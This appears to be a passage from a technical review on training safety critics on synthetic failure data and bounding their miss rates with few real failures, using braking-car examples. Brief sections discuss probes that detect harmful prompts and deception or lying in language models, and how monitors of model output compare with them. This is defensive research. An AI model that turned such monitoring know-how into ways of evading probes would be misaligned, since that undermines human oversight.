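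The critic's scores were far too low in many of these tasks. Some fell to around minus 100 million, although every real reward lay between 0 and 1. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, the extreme underestimates were much smaller, which suggests wrong predictions were their main cause. But even with perfect predictions, MBPO did not reliably learn faster than SAC, which uses no synthetic data, in four of the six tasks they tested this way.

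Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced much of the problem to how MBPO trains its model. One network predicts both the change in the robot's state and the reward. If the state changes are about 100 times as large as the rewards, their squared errors are about 10,000 times as large, so training does little to correct errors in the predicted rewards. In the humanoid task, the predicted rewards clustered near zero. Most of the critic's training data came from synthetic steps, so the critic learned to predict little reward whatever the robot did.

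Rescaling the states and rewards separately corrected the rewards, but the dynamics needed a different fix. MBPO predicts the change from one state to the next, which made its predictions highly uncertain in these tasks. Predicting the next state directly reduced this uncertainty. Neither change was enough alone, but together they allowed MBPO to outperform SAC on five of the seven tasks that MBPO had failed in this version of the experiment.

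These experiments concern reward critics, but a world model that predicts failure labels along with states could have the same fault. Most labels are 0, so predictions of a neglected label would probably drift towards 0. This drift makes a reward critic pessimistic, but in a safety critic it would cause false-safe errors, because imagined crashes would be labelled safe. PROCO avoids this particular fault because it computes labels with code.

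The two tasks that the repairs did not solve involve a hopping robot with a contact sensor, whose readings jump when the foot touches the ground. A single bell curve fits these jumps poorly. Removing the sensor let the repaired algorithm match SAC on one of the two tasks. Removing contact data may not be an option for a safety critic, because many of the failures it has to predict begin with a contact.

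Rejecting or penalising uncertain synthetic data did not solve the problem. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two variants of MBPO that use these methods on the humanoid task, and both failed until the researchers repaired the underlying model.

A filter on rollouts can also improve an agent without making it safer. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, discard an imagined rollout if an ensemble disagrees unusually strongly about too many of its steps. They also reward the agent for exploring uncertain places. In a simulated driving task, their agent drove 502 m per episode on average, compared with 391 m for the standard Dreamer agent, but its crash intensity rose from 2,449 to 3,064. Per metre, the two agents had about the same crash intensity. Such a filter has another drawback for training a safety critic, because the rollouts it discards may include the only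 examples of some kinds of failure.

### Failures that only an unrealistic adversary could cause

An adversary that is too strong makes the critic classify safe states as bound to fail. In the braking-car example, the adversary's force budget determines the size of this error. When Seo and Bajcsy removed LUCID's check for unfamiliar states, implausible latent disturbances caused the same error in its critic.

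To find such failures, an engineer can compare the weakest disturbance that causes each synthetic crash with measurements from normal driving. A car 39 m from the wall at 20 m/s crashes only if its braking stays 0.87 m/s² below its nominal value throughout the stop. If measured braking never falls more than 0.3 m/s² below nominal, the engineer can discard this crash and keep those that begin within 35.1 m of the wall at this speed. This works only if the measurements include the worst roads the car will drive on.

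### Surface traces

When every failure is synthetic and every safe example is real, a critic can reach a low training error by learning to tell synthetic examples from real ones, without learning anything about the hazard. Suppose a world model produces slightly blurred images, and all blurred images in the training data show crashes. A critic that checks only for blur classifies this data perfectly and also does well on a held-out test set from the same source. In a real car, where every image is sharp, it rates everything as safe.

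PROCO creates part of this risk by discarding every imagined trajectory without a violation. But its widened cost function also marks some recorded steps as unsafe, so whether a step was imagined or recorded doesn't fully determine its label. Yi and colleagues avoided the problem for their humanoid by generating both safe examples and collisions with the same procedure.

The measurements below come from classifiers that recognise existing failures in robot images or harmful content in text, not from safety critics, which have to predict a failure before it happens.

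The closest case in robotics is *Guardian* (2025), in which Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues trained a vision-language model to judge whether a robot's plan is correct and whether the robot completed each step. They made synthetic failures in a simulator by changing the robot's movements, for example by leaving the gripper open. With recordings of real robots, they mostly kept the images and changed the written instruction so that a successful movement no longer matched it. They tested the model on both kinds of synthetic failure and on three collections of real robot recordings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

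| Training failures | Simulated | Edited recordings | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 69 | 65 | 73 | 75 |
| Simulated | 82 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 66 |
| Edited recordings | 65 | 86 | 71 | 68 | 77 |
| Both | 85 | 88 | 78 | 83 | 85 |

Training on either generator's failures raised accuracy by 17 points on failures from that generator and by at most one point on failures from the other. On the real recordings, training on simulated failures alone lowered accuracy by 9 points in one collection and raised it by 4 points in another. Training on both kinds helped everywhere. Part of this gain may come from having more data, since accuracy also rose with the size of the combined set.

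The results on UR5-Fail may somewhat overstate the critic's performance. The dataset's failed movements come from real robot runs, but Pacaud and colleagues made its faulty plans with the same method used for the training data.

Their edits may also leave a surface trace. To show a robot making no progress, they replaced the final image of a recording with the first. Two identical images therefore always mean failure in this data, but the arm has usually moved after a real failed grasp. They chose simple edits because image-editing models are still physically unreliable. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) raises the same concern about failures generated by world models and recommends checking each one for validity.

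For language models, the clearest evidence comes from *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so a prompt's source predicted its label here too, although the datasets did not differ as synthetic versus real.

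The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. They detected between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two new collections, depending on the model and the training data. A probe on the largest Llama model in the study fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on one of the new collections, but still classified 94.6% of new harmless prompts correctly. Almost all of its errors were therefore harmful prompts classified as safe.

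Three further tests showed what the probes had learned:

- A simple statistical classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original collections, so a classifier could do well there without understanding harm.
- Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each prompt and kept its structure, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. After rewording, they classified most of them correctly.
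- The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process on a computer.

Other results are more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a language model believes to be false, using text that did not come from the model's own behaviour. Larger probes trained on more data worked on long, realistic agent tasks. The strongest outperformed monitors that read only the model's output, even though those monitors cost orders of magnitude more to run.

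*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* suggests why transfer sometimes fails. A deception probe restricted to a few of the main directions of variation in its training activations worked almost as well on three new datasets as probes trained on those datasets. The useful signal was already in the activations, mixed with features specific to the training set. The same could be true of a critic's latent states, but this would need its own test.

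### Safe examples from the same generator

The simplest test for surface traces is to generate safe examples the same way as the failures. An engineer can roll out the model twice from each starting state, once with late braking and once with early braking. Both rollouts have the same blur, but only the late-braking one ends in a crash. If the critic flags many of the safe rollouts while rating similar recorded states as safe, it is probably reacting to the trace.

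Adding such pairs to the training data also makes the trace less useful as a shortcut. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) does this for a filter that screens the inputs and outputs of AI agents. It uses 74 language models, each of which writes pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless, that share superficial features. The two examples in a pair also have to be close in content. If every safe rollout starts 80 m from the wall and every crash starts at 20 m, the critic can separate them without learning where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies.

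A variation uses only recorded safe trajectories, so it needs no failures. The engineer feeds the recorded actions into the world model and compares the critic's score for each predicted latent state with its score for the encoding of the real image from the same moment. The physical situation is the same, so a large difference must come from a surface trace or a prediction error.

Where real failures exist, a generator can copy them. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used language models to rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, of which 184 remained harmful. It found no significant difference in how language models behaved when given the originals and the rewritten versions. But it tested how chat models respond to harmful text, so a classifier trained on the rewritten posts might still pick up traces of the generator.

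The engineer can also remove the hazard and leave everything else unchanged, as Wang and colleagues did with their prompts. If the engineer removes the wall from a synthetic crash, the critic's score should drop to zero. If the score stays high, it depends on something other than the wall.

Comparing generated trajectories with recorded ones can reveal errors in the model's dynamics, but only for manoeuvres in the recordings. Tests that use only generated examples can't reveal these errors. For example, with braking deceleration set to 8 m/s², the model produces matching pairs of crashes and safe stops on either side of 25 m, and a critic can separate them perfectly even if that deceleration is wrong.

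### Training on one generator and testing on another

A second generator can reveal errors that are specific to the first. For the braking car, a critic trained on rollouts from the test-track model learns a boundary at 25 m, while one trained on the true brakes against an adversary with a budget of 1 m/s² learns a boundary at 40 m. The critics disagree only between 25 m and 40 m, so real measurements would be most useful there.

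The test should run in both directions, as in the table of robot failures, because one generator may cover only part of what the other does. A critic that fails on the second generator's data may not have learned an artifact, since the second generator may be wrong. Checking a sample of the disputed trajectories by hand can help distinguish these cases.

Agreement between generators is weaker evidence when they share data or assumptions. Two dynamics models fitted to the same test-track recordings will both reproduce the braking deceleration in those recordings, say 8 m/s², even if their networks differ. The generators should therefore rely on different data or assumptions. For example, one could be a learned model and the other a physics simulator with braking parameters taken from road measurements.

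### Telling synthetic examples from real ones

A third test is to train a separate classifier, called a *discriminator*, to distinguish synthetic examples from real ones. If it does no better than chance on held-out data, it has found no usable trace of the generator. With 1,000 held-out examples, half synthetic and half real, an accuracy between about 47% and 53% is consistent with guessing.

The discriminator must compare real and generated examples that have the same safety label. *Fence* (2026), a system that trains small filters for language-model applications, instead compares examples with different labels. It gives a language model pairs of texts and asks which one is real, but its instructions define the real text as safe and the synthetic one as harmful, and tell the model to look for both harmful content and unnaturally tidy writing. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether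 the model detected the harm or the artificial style. For a car, the discriminator should compare recorded safe driving with generated safe driving from similar states.

If a discriminator can tell generated data from recorded data, the generator has left a trace, but the critic may not use it. The engineer can check whether it does by running the critic on the same safe moment in recorded and generated form, as described above. A discriminator may also miss a trace that a larger network could find, so it is safest to give the discriminator the same inputs as the critic and at least as many parameters.

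The discriminator can also expose wrong dynamics if its data include the right manoeuvre. If the real car can brake at up to 6 m/s² and the simulated one at up to 8 m/s², recordings of gentle braking look the same for both, because the driver never reaches either limit. But if the engineer records a few emergency stops from 20 m/s on an ordinary empty road, the difference is easy to detect, because the real car needs 33.3 m to stop and the simulated one needs 25 m.

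## Testing a synthetically trained critic with few real failures

Checks for generator artifacts can show that a critic is flawed, but they don't measure how often it misses real failures. Measuring that requires real failures, and an engineer usually has very few.

### Why synthetic test scores are circular

The easiest test is to hold back some of the synthetic failures from training and score the critic on them. Suppose the critic learned from the model with the strong brakes, which puts the boundary at 25 m instead of 33.3 m for a car at 20 m/s. It makes no errors on the held-back rollouts, because the same model produced their labels. But on the road it misclassifies one in six states if the test states are spread evenly over the last 50 m.

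For any fixed set of states,

real error ≤ disagreement with the generator + the generator's own error

A synthetic test measures only the disagreement between the critic and the generator, which is zero here. It cannot measure the generator's own error, which is one in six, even with a million more rollouts. The test can still be used to reject a critic that has failed to learn even the generator's boundary.

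### What 20 out of 20 shows

The *miss rate* is the probability that the critic misses a new real failure from the same source as the test failures. Suppose the critic catches all 20 failures in a test. A critic with a 10% miss rate would also catch all 20 in about 12% of such tests (0.9²⁰), so the result doesn't rule out a miss rate of 10%.

The usual upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect result would have a probability of only 5%. With n failures and none missed, this means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

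p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 failures, the bound is 13.9%. The table also shows the bound if the critic misses one failure.

| Real failures in the test | Bound with none missed | Bound with one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

These are Clopper–Pearson bounds. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to decide whether to accept a control policy from an outside supplier, and warns against the more familiar method of adding a multiple of the standard error to the average. With no misses in 20, the standard error is zero, so that method would put the upper bound at zero too.

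The same calculation applies to whole systems. In Nakamura and colleagues' test with the bag of sweets, the filtered robot spilled in 4 of 15 runs (27%), which gives a 95% upper bound of 51% on its spill rate.

Testing several critics on the same failures and keeping the best one makes the result less reliable, because one of them may do well by luck. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) compares many robot policies at once and uses bounds that hold for all of them together. With five critics, an engineer can do the same by allowing each critic's bound a 1% chance of being wrong instead of 5%. For a critic that catches 20 out of 20 failures, the upper bound on the miss rate then rises from 13.9% to 20.6%.

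### One crash counts once

A recorded crash contains many doomed states. If the car starts braking 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, sampling every 0.1 s gives 23 of them, so 20 such crashes give 460. A critic that flags all 460 seems to have a miss rate below 0.65%.

That figure is valid only if the critic's errors on different states are independent. Consecutive frames share the same road, brakes, lighting and driver, so a critic that fails on one will often fail on the rest. Suppose one crash in ten happens on a wet road, and the critic misses every frame of those crashes and no others. A sample of 20 crashes has a 12% chance of including no wet roads, and the critic would then score 460 out of 460 despite a true miss rate of 10%.

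Separate robot trials may also be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. What counts as a separate trial depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). Fifty spills from one bag therefore provide only one example of how the critic handles a new bag.

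Each crash should thus give one result, and the engineer has to decide in advance what counts as a catch. Flagging the car 1 m from the wall is too late to help, so an alarm should count only if it comes while full braking could still prevent the crash. For the car, that means at least v²/12 from the wall.

### Failure-free operation

The same formula gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, on the failure probability per run after n independent runs without a failure. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. After a thousand stops without a crash, the upper bound on the crash risk is about 0.3% per stop.

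Test driving takes too long to measure rare failures. To show a rate below one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, estimates that showing a vehicle is reliable, as measured by injuries and deaths, would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. It concludes that test drives alone can't provide the evidence.

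A failure-free record may also provide no evidence of whether the critic works. If the careful driver makes the thousand stops, the filter never has to act, so even a critic that rated every state as safe would pass.

### Substitutes for real failures

Sometimes an engineer can make failures harmless. In the braking example, the wall is only a line painted across the road, so a car can overrun it hundreds of times without damage. The line is a fair substitute for testing braking because the car's stopping distance doesn't depend on what stands at the end of the road. However, engineers can't use it to test whether a camera-based critic would recognise a concrete wall. Even small differences can matter. Nakamura and colleagues found that a filter trained on soft bags of sweets failed with stiffer ones.

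Near misses are easier to collect than crashes, but they mostly reveal false-unsafe errors. If the car brakes fully from 34 m at 20 m/s and stops 0.7 m short of the wall, 34 m was a safe distance. This result reveals the error in a critic that puts the boundary at 50 m, but not in one that puts it at 25 m.

A tester can also count near misses as failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) defines a situation as unsafe when a measurement, such as the distance to the nearest car, falls below a chosen limit. A larger limit gives more events to test on, but it tests a different boundary. If every position within 5 m of the wall counts as a failure, the boundary at 20 m/s is 38.3 m, and a critic could do well at that boundary and still miss real crashes.

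A critic can score recorded failures without any new accident. But once a filter changes an action, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Seo and colleagues therefore repeated 50 recorded action sequences on a real Jenga tower with their filter running, and the tower fell four times. Even if all 50 trials count as independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 17%. Replay also covers only weaknesses that have already caused a failure, which is why it found no failures in one of Uesato and colleagues' humanoid agents.

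Researchers can compare a new critic with one already trained on plentiful real failures, as Xue and colleagues did for PROCO. The comparison covers many more states than a few crashes would, but it can't reveal errors that the two critics share. It also requires many real failures, which are usually unavailable, so it works better for testing a training method than for testing a critic for a new machine.

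Staged deployment starts where mistakes do little harm and expands from there. A car might first drive at 10 m/s, then at 20 and 30. The model with the strong brakes puts the boundary 2.1 m too close to the wall at 10 m/s, 8.3 m at 20 m/s and 18.8 m at 30 m/s. A filter with 3 m of extra margin would pass every test at 10 m/s and crash at 20 m/s. Successful runs at one speed therefore don't count towards the number required at another.

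Simulated trials can make a small number of real ones more informative. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines the two to compute a confidence interval for a robot's real performance. The method helps more when simulated results correlate more strongly with real ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulation can reduce the variance of a simple average by only a quarter, which saves about one real trial in four.

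### Fifteen systems and three sources of labels

On a system with few state variables, an engineer can compute the true hazard boundary on a grid and compare the critic with it. The comparison covers every state, but only for the model used to compute the boundary. A method that works on a small system may also fail on another.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a dissertation from October 2026, shows how much results can vary. It trains reachability critics for 15 simulated systems with 2 to 13 state variables, and uses the critics as barrier functions. The network and training settings stay the same for each system, and only the source of the labels changes:

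- *No labels.* The critic learns only from how far its scores violate the reachability equation. As with the critic that returned −100 m everywhere, a constant score can satisfy this equation without containing any information about the hazard.
- *Labels from sampled actions.* A planner simulates random sequences of actions from each state, improves them over five rounds and records the best safety margin it finds.
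- *Labels from extreme actions.* A search considers only the limits of each control, such as full braking or full acceleration, and keeps the most promising sequences at every step.

The search over extreme actions relies on the systems' motion responding linearly to their controls, so that at almost every state one of the best actions is at a limit. A car 34 m from the wall at 20 m/s has to brake almost fully for more than three seconds to avoid hitting it. A sampler that rarely draws such a sequence may find only crashes and wrongly label the state as doomed.

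To validate each critic, Derajić draws starting states, about half of which the critic rates as safe. From each state, a simulation follows the actions the critic rates best and records whether the system violates its constraint. The false-safe rate is the share of states rated safe that lead to a violation. The false-unsafe rate is the share of states rated unsafe from which the system stays safe.

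This false-safe rate differs from the miss rate, which is the share of doomed states that the critic rates as safe. If 1% of all states are doomed and a critic rates every state as safe, its false-safe rate is 1% and its miss rate is 100%.

The table gives the false-safe rate followed by the false-unsafe rate for five of the systems, averaged over five training runs.

| System | No labels | Sampled actions | Extreme actions |
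|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100% / 0% | 0% / 16.0% | 0% / 1.1% |
| Pole on a cart | 88.1% / 0.7% | No state rated safe | 0.2% / 2.6% |
| Robot and pedestrian | 6.1% / 4.5% | 0.3% / 37.1% | 0.2% / 2.4% |
| Landing rocket | 76.5% / 0.1% | 56.4% / 3.0% | 1.2% / 6.0% |
| Quadrotor | 5.8% / 11.2% | 1.2% / 9.5% | 1.1% / 10.1% |

Although the critic had learned from labels, more than half of the states it rated as safe on the landing rocket led to a violation. Without labels, this false-safe rate exceeded half on four systems, including the pendulum, which has only two state variables. In four of the five training runs for the pendulum, the critic rated no state as safe, and in the fifth, every state it rated as safe led to a violation.

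When the labels came from extreme actions, the false-safe rate stayed below 1.2% on all 15 systems, and the false-unsafe rate ranged from 1.1% to 10.6%. For the seven systems with at most four state variables, Derajić also computed the exact safe region. The critic's region overlapped it by 93% to 99.8%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area.

The low false-unsafe rates in the first column are misleading. The simulation follows the critic's own actions, so if those actions fail from almost every state, few states rated unsafe can turn out to be safe. The landing rocket's rate of 0.1% therefore doesn't mean the critic found the boundary.

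The labels also have to cover a long enough period. When Derajić shortened the search for an underwater vehicle to 0.8 seconds, less than the vehicle needs to brake, the false-safe rate rose from about 1.2% to 3.9%.

None of these rates includes errors in the dynamics model, because the labels, the training and the validation all use the same one.

A test on a real robot included some of these errors. In ten trials, one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed the robot's path, and it avoided all of them. Ten trials without a collision put an upper bound of 26% on the collision rate. In one trial, the critic's score became slightly negative as the pedestrians passed. In *VertexCBF*, a shorter account of the 15-system study, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) attribute this to differences between the model and the real robot, such as slipping tyres and delayed sensor readings. They had made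 the robot and the pedestrians a few centimetres larger in the model to allow for such errors.

### Why the filter needs its own test

A critic can do well on recorded states and still cause a crash when a filter relies on it, because the filter changes which states the machine visits. Suppose a critic puts the car's boundary at 32.3 m from the wall at 20 m/s, when the true boundary is 33.3 m. If an engineer tests it on doomed states spread evenly between the wall and the true boundary, the critic misses only the 3% that lie between the two boundaries.

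Now a filter uses this critic while the task policy keeps driving towards the wall. The filter lets the car coast until it is 32.3 m from the wall and then brakes fully, and the car hits the wall at 3.5 m/s. This happens on every approach, because the filter always lets the car enter the one metre where the critic is wrong. The crash rate is therefore 100%, even though the critic's miss rate in the recorded test was only 3%.

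The recorded test can also make a critic look worse than it is, if the critic misjudges many states that the filtered machine never reaches.

The actions that the filter substitutes also matter. For the pole on a cart, the region that Derajić's critic without labels rated as safe overlapped 65% with the exact safe region. At least 65% of the states in it were therefore truly safe, but 88% led to a violation. Many of these failures occurred because the critic's scores led the filter to choose the wrong action when a safe one was available. A test that only compared the critic's labels with the true ones would have missed these failures.

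A filter can make a machine less safe. In Seo and colleagues' block-plucking task, the plain latent filter raised one policy's failure rate from 44% to 51%.

A *closed-loop* test runs the task policy, the critic and the fallback actions together, so that each action affects the critic's next input. The test has to use the same filter as the finished machine. Derajić's simulations ran in a closed loop, but they used the actions the critic rated highest at every step, whereas the filter on the real robot changes the planned action as little as possible.

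The test also has to record whether the machine did its job. GS and colleagues count a run as a failure if it violates the safety constraint or misses its goal, so a robot can't pass by standing still. They repeat the runs with different amounts of noise in the sensors and controls, and accept the policy only under conditions where the upper bound on its failure rate is low enough. For a safety filter, it also helps to report the two kinds of failure separately, since an unfinished delivery usually does less harm than a collision.

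The best way to compare runs with and without the filter is to pair runs that share the same starting conditions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that about 57 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. Estimating a single success rate to within 10 points takes about 100 real runs.

### What Conformal Reachability certifies

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, certify a whole policy instead of a critic. Their method gives a lower bound on the probability that a system stays safe for K steps from a random starting state. The dynamics can be unknown and random, and they don't have to be smooth. The certificate takes three steps:

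1. Train a network to predict the next state, and use it to predict whole trajectories under the policy.
2. Run the policy on the actual system from 1,000 random starting states. Use conformal prediction to set an error margin for each time step, so that at least 90% of new trajectories should stay within the margins throughout.
3. Draw another 2,000 starting states and predict a trajectory from each. A start passes if no state within the error margins is unsafe.

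If a share v of N starts passes, the probability of staying safe is at least

(v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

The square root corrects for testing only N starts, α is the permitted share of trajectories that leave the margins, and δ is the permitted chance that the sample of starts is misleading. Ma and colleagues use α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000. Even if every start passes, the bound is (1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. An 83% certificate is far too weak for a car, but it holds for an unknown system and doesn't require any failures in the recorded runs.

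The theorem requires three demanding assumptions. The starting states must be independent draws from the distribution the machine will encounter in use, and separate from the data used to set the error margins. The policy must observe the complete state, which rules out most systems that rely on cameras. The margins must hold with at least 90% probability from every starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees only an average over starting states. If 8% of runs begin on a wet road, the margins could fail on every wet run and still meet the 90% average.

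Ma and colleagues also train policies to obtain strong certificates. In a task with a pole on a cart, their policy had a high guaranteed probability of staying safe for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while the guarantees for five other methods were of no use beyond 20 steps. In the drone tasks, some of the other methods got good certificates because their drones learned to stay almost still.

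To certify a safety filter this way, an engineer would treat the task policy and the filter as one policy. Any change to the critic or its threshold changes that policy, so the engineer would need new recordings to calculate the error margins.

### Setting the threshold with 30 failures

Luo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set a warning threshold from real failures. Their system forecasts how a situation will develop and scores the forecast, but this way of setting the threshold works with any score, including one from a synthetically trained critic.

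For the car, the engineer can take 30 real crashes and look up the critic's score at the last moment when full braking could have prevented each one. The threshold is the highest of these 30 scores, so the filter would have intervened in time in all of them. The filter misses a new crash only if that crash's score is higher than all 30. For a crash from the same source, the probability of a miss is 1/31, or 3.2%, by the ranking argument behind UNISafe's threshold.

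The 3.2%, like UNISafe's guarantee, is an average over the possible sets of 30 crashes. About 21% of those sets would produce a threshold with a miss rate above 5%, and 5% would produce one with a miss rate above 9.5%, which matches the bound the earlier table gave for catching 30 out of 30.

Luo and colleagues argue that the average can be enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision. It is less adequate for a company with a large fleet, because a threshold that is poor by chance would affect every car.

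The guarantee holds however bad the critic is, but a bad critic causes more false alarms. Suppose the critic was trained on the model with the strong brakes, and one of the 30 crashes happened at 30 m/s. The critic puts the boundary for that speed at 56.25 m instead of 75 m, so its score at the last safe moment is +18.75 m. With a threshold of +18.75 m, the filter intervenes 25 m from the wall at 10 m/s, three times as far away as necessary.

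Having too few failures also leads to a high false-alarm rate. Luo and colleagues prove that if warnings depend only on how the scores rank, this type of guarantee with T failures and a miss rate of at most ε requires a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + T)ε. With ten failures and a target miss rate of 5%, the false-alarm rate must be at least 45%. They find that about 30 failures are enough in practice for that target.

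### Dividing up 100 real failures

Suppose an engineer has records of 100 independent crashes and wants to show that the critic misses fewer than 5% of crashes. The final test needs at least 59 of the records, and setting the threshold takes about 30, which leaves about 11 for training. Synthetic failures can supply most of the training data, but they can't replace real ones in the final test.

1. **Group and split.** Put everything recorded during one crash into the same group, and treat crashes that share a cause, such as one faulty vehicle, as a single incident. Define a catch, then assign the 100 crashes to the three sets at random and lock away the 59.
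2. **Train.** Train the critic on synthetic failures and check it for generator artifacts. Use the 11 training crashes to look for errors in the generator. If they show that the real car brakes at 6 m/s² and the model at 8 m/s², correct the model and train again. This set can be used as often as necessary.
3. **Set the threshold.** Freeze the critic and score the 30 crashes. Brakes vary between cars, and one that manages only 5.8 m/s² has its last safe moment at 34.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s, where the critic's score is +1.2 m. If this is the highest score, the threshold has to be at least 1.2 m.
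4. **Add a margin.** A threshold exactly at the highest score would probably fail the final test. The critic catches all 59 test crashes only if the highest score among all 89 belongs to one of the 30, and the chance of that is 30/89, or 34%. A better chance requires a higher threshold, based for example on the weakest brakes that the car's maintenance rules allow.
5. **Test once.** Run the critic on the 59 crashes. If it catches all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is just under 5%. If it misses one, the bound is 7.8%. Repairing the critic and repeating the test on the same crashes would make the bound invalid, so those crashes now belong to the training set. *Physical AI* also warns that bounds of this kind don't allow an engineer to stop testing as soon as the results look good.
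6. **Test the filter.** Let the complete system drive towards a painted line from varied speeds, on different roads and with several cars. If 299 independent approaches end without an overrun, the risk per approach is below 1% under those conditions. Count the approaches on which the filter stopped the car unnecessarily, and add any overruns to the stock of real failures for the next version.

The 5% bound applies to the overall mix of crashes in the records. If 12 of the 59 test crashes happened on wet roads and the critic caught all 12, the bound for wet roads alone is 22%. If the engineer staged some of the crashes, the mix may differ from that in real traffic. Importance weights can correct the estimated miss rate, but the exact bounds in the table no longer apply.

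With fewer real failures, the final test should keep most of them.

| Real failures | Training | Threshold | Final test | Bound with none missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 11 | 30 | 59 | 5.0% |

With only 20 real failures, the engineer has to choose the threshold using synthetic failures and measurements such as braking distances, and add a generous margin. Using half of the real failures to set the threshold would leave ten for the test and raise the bound to 25.9%.
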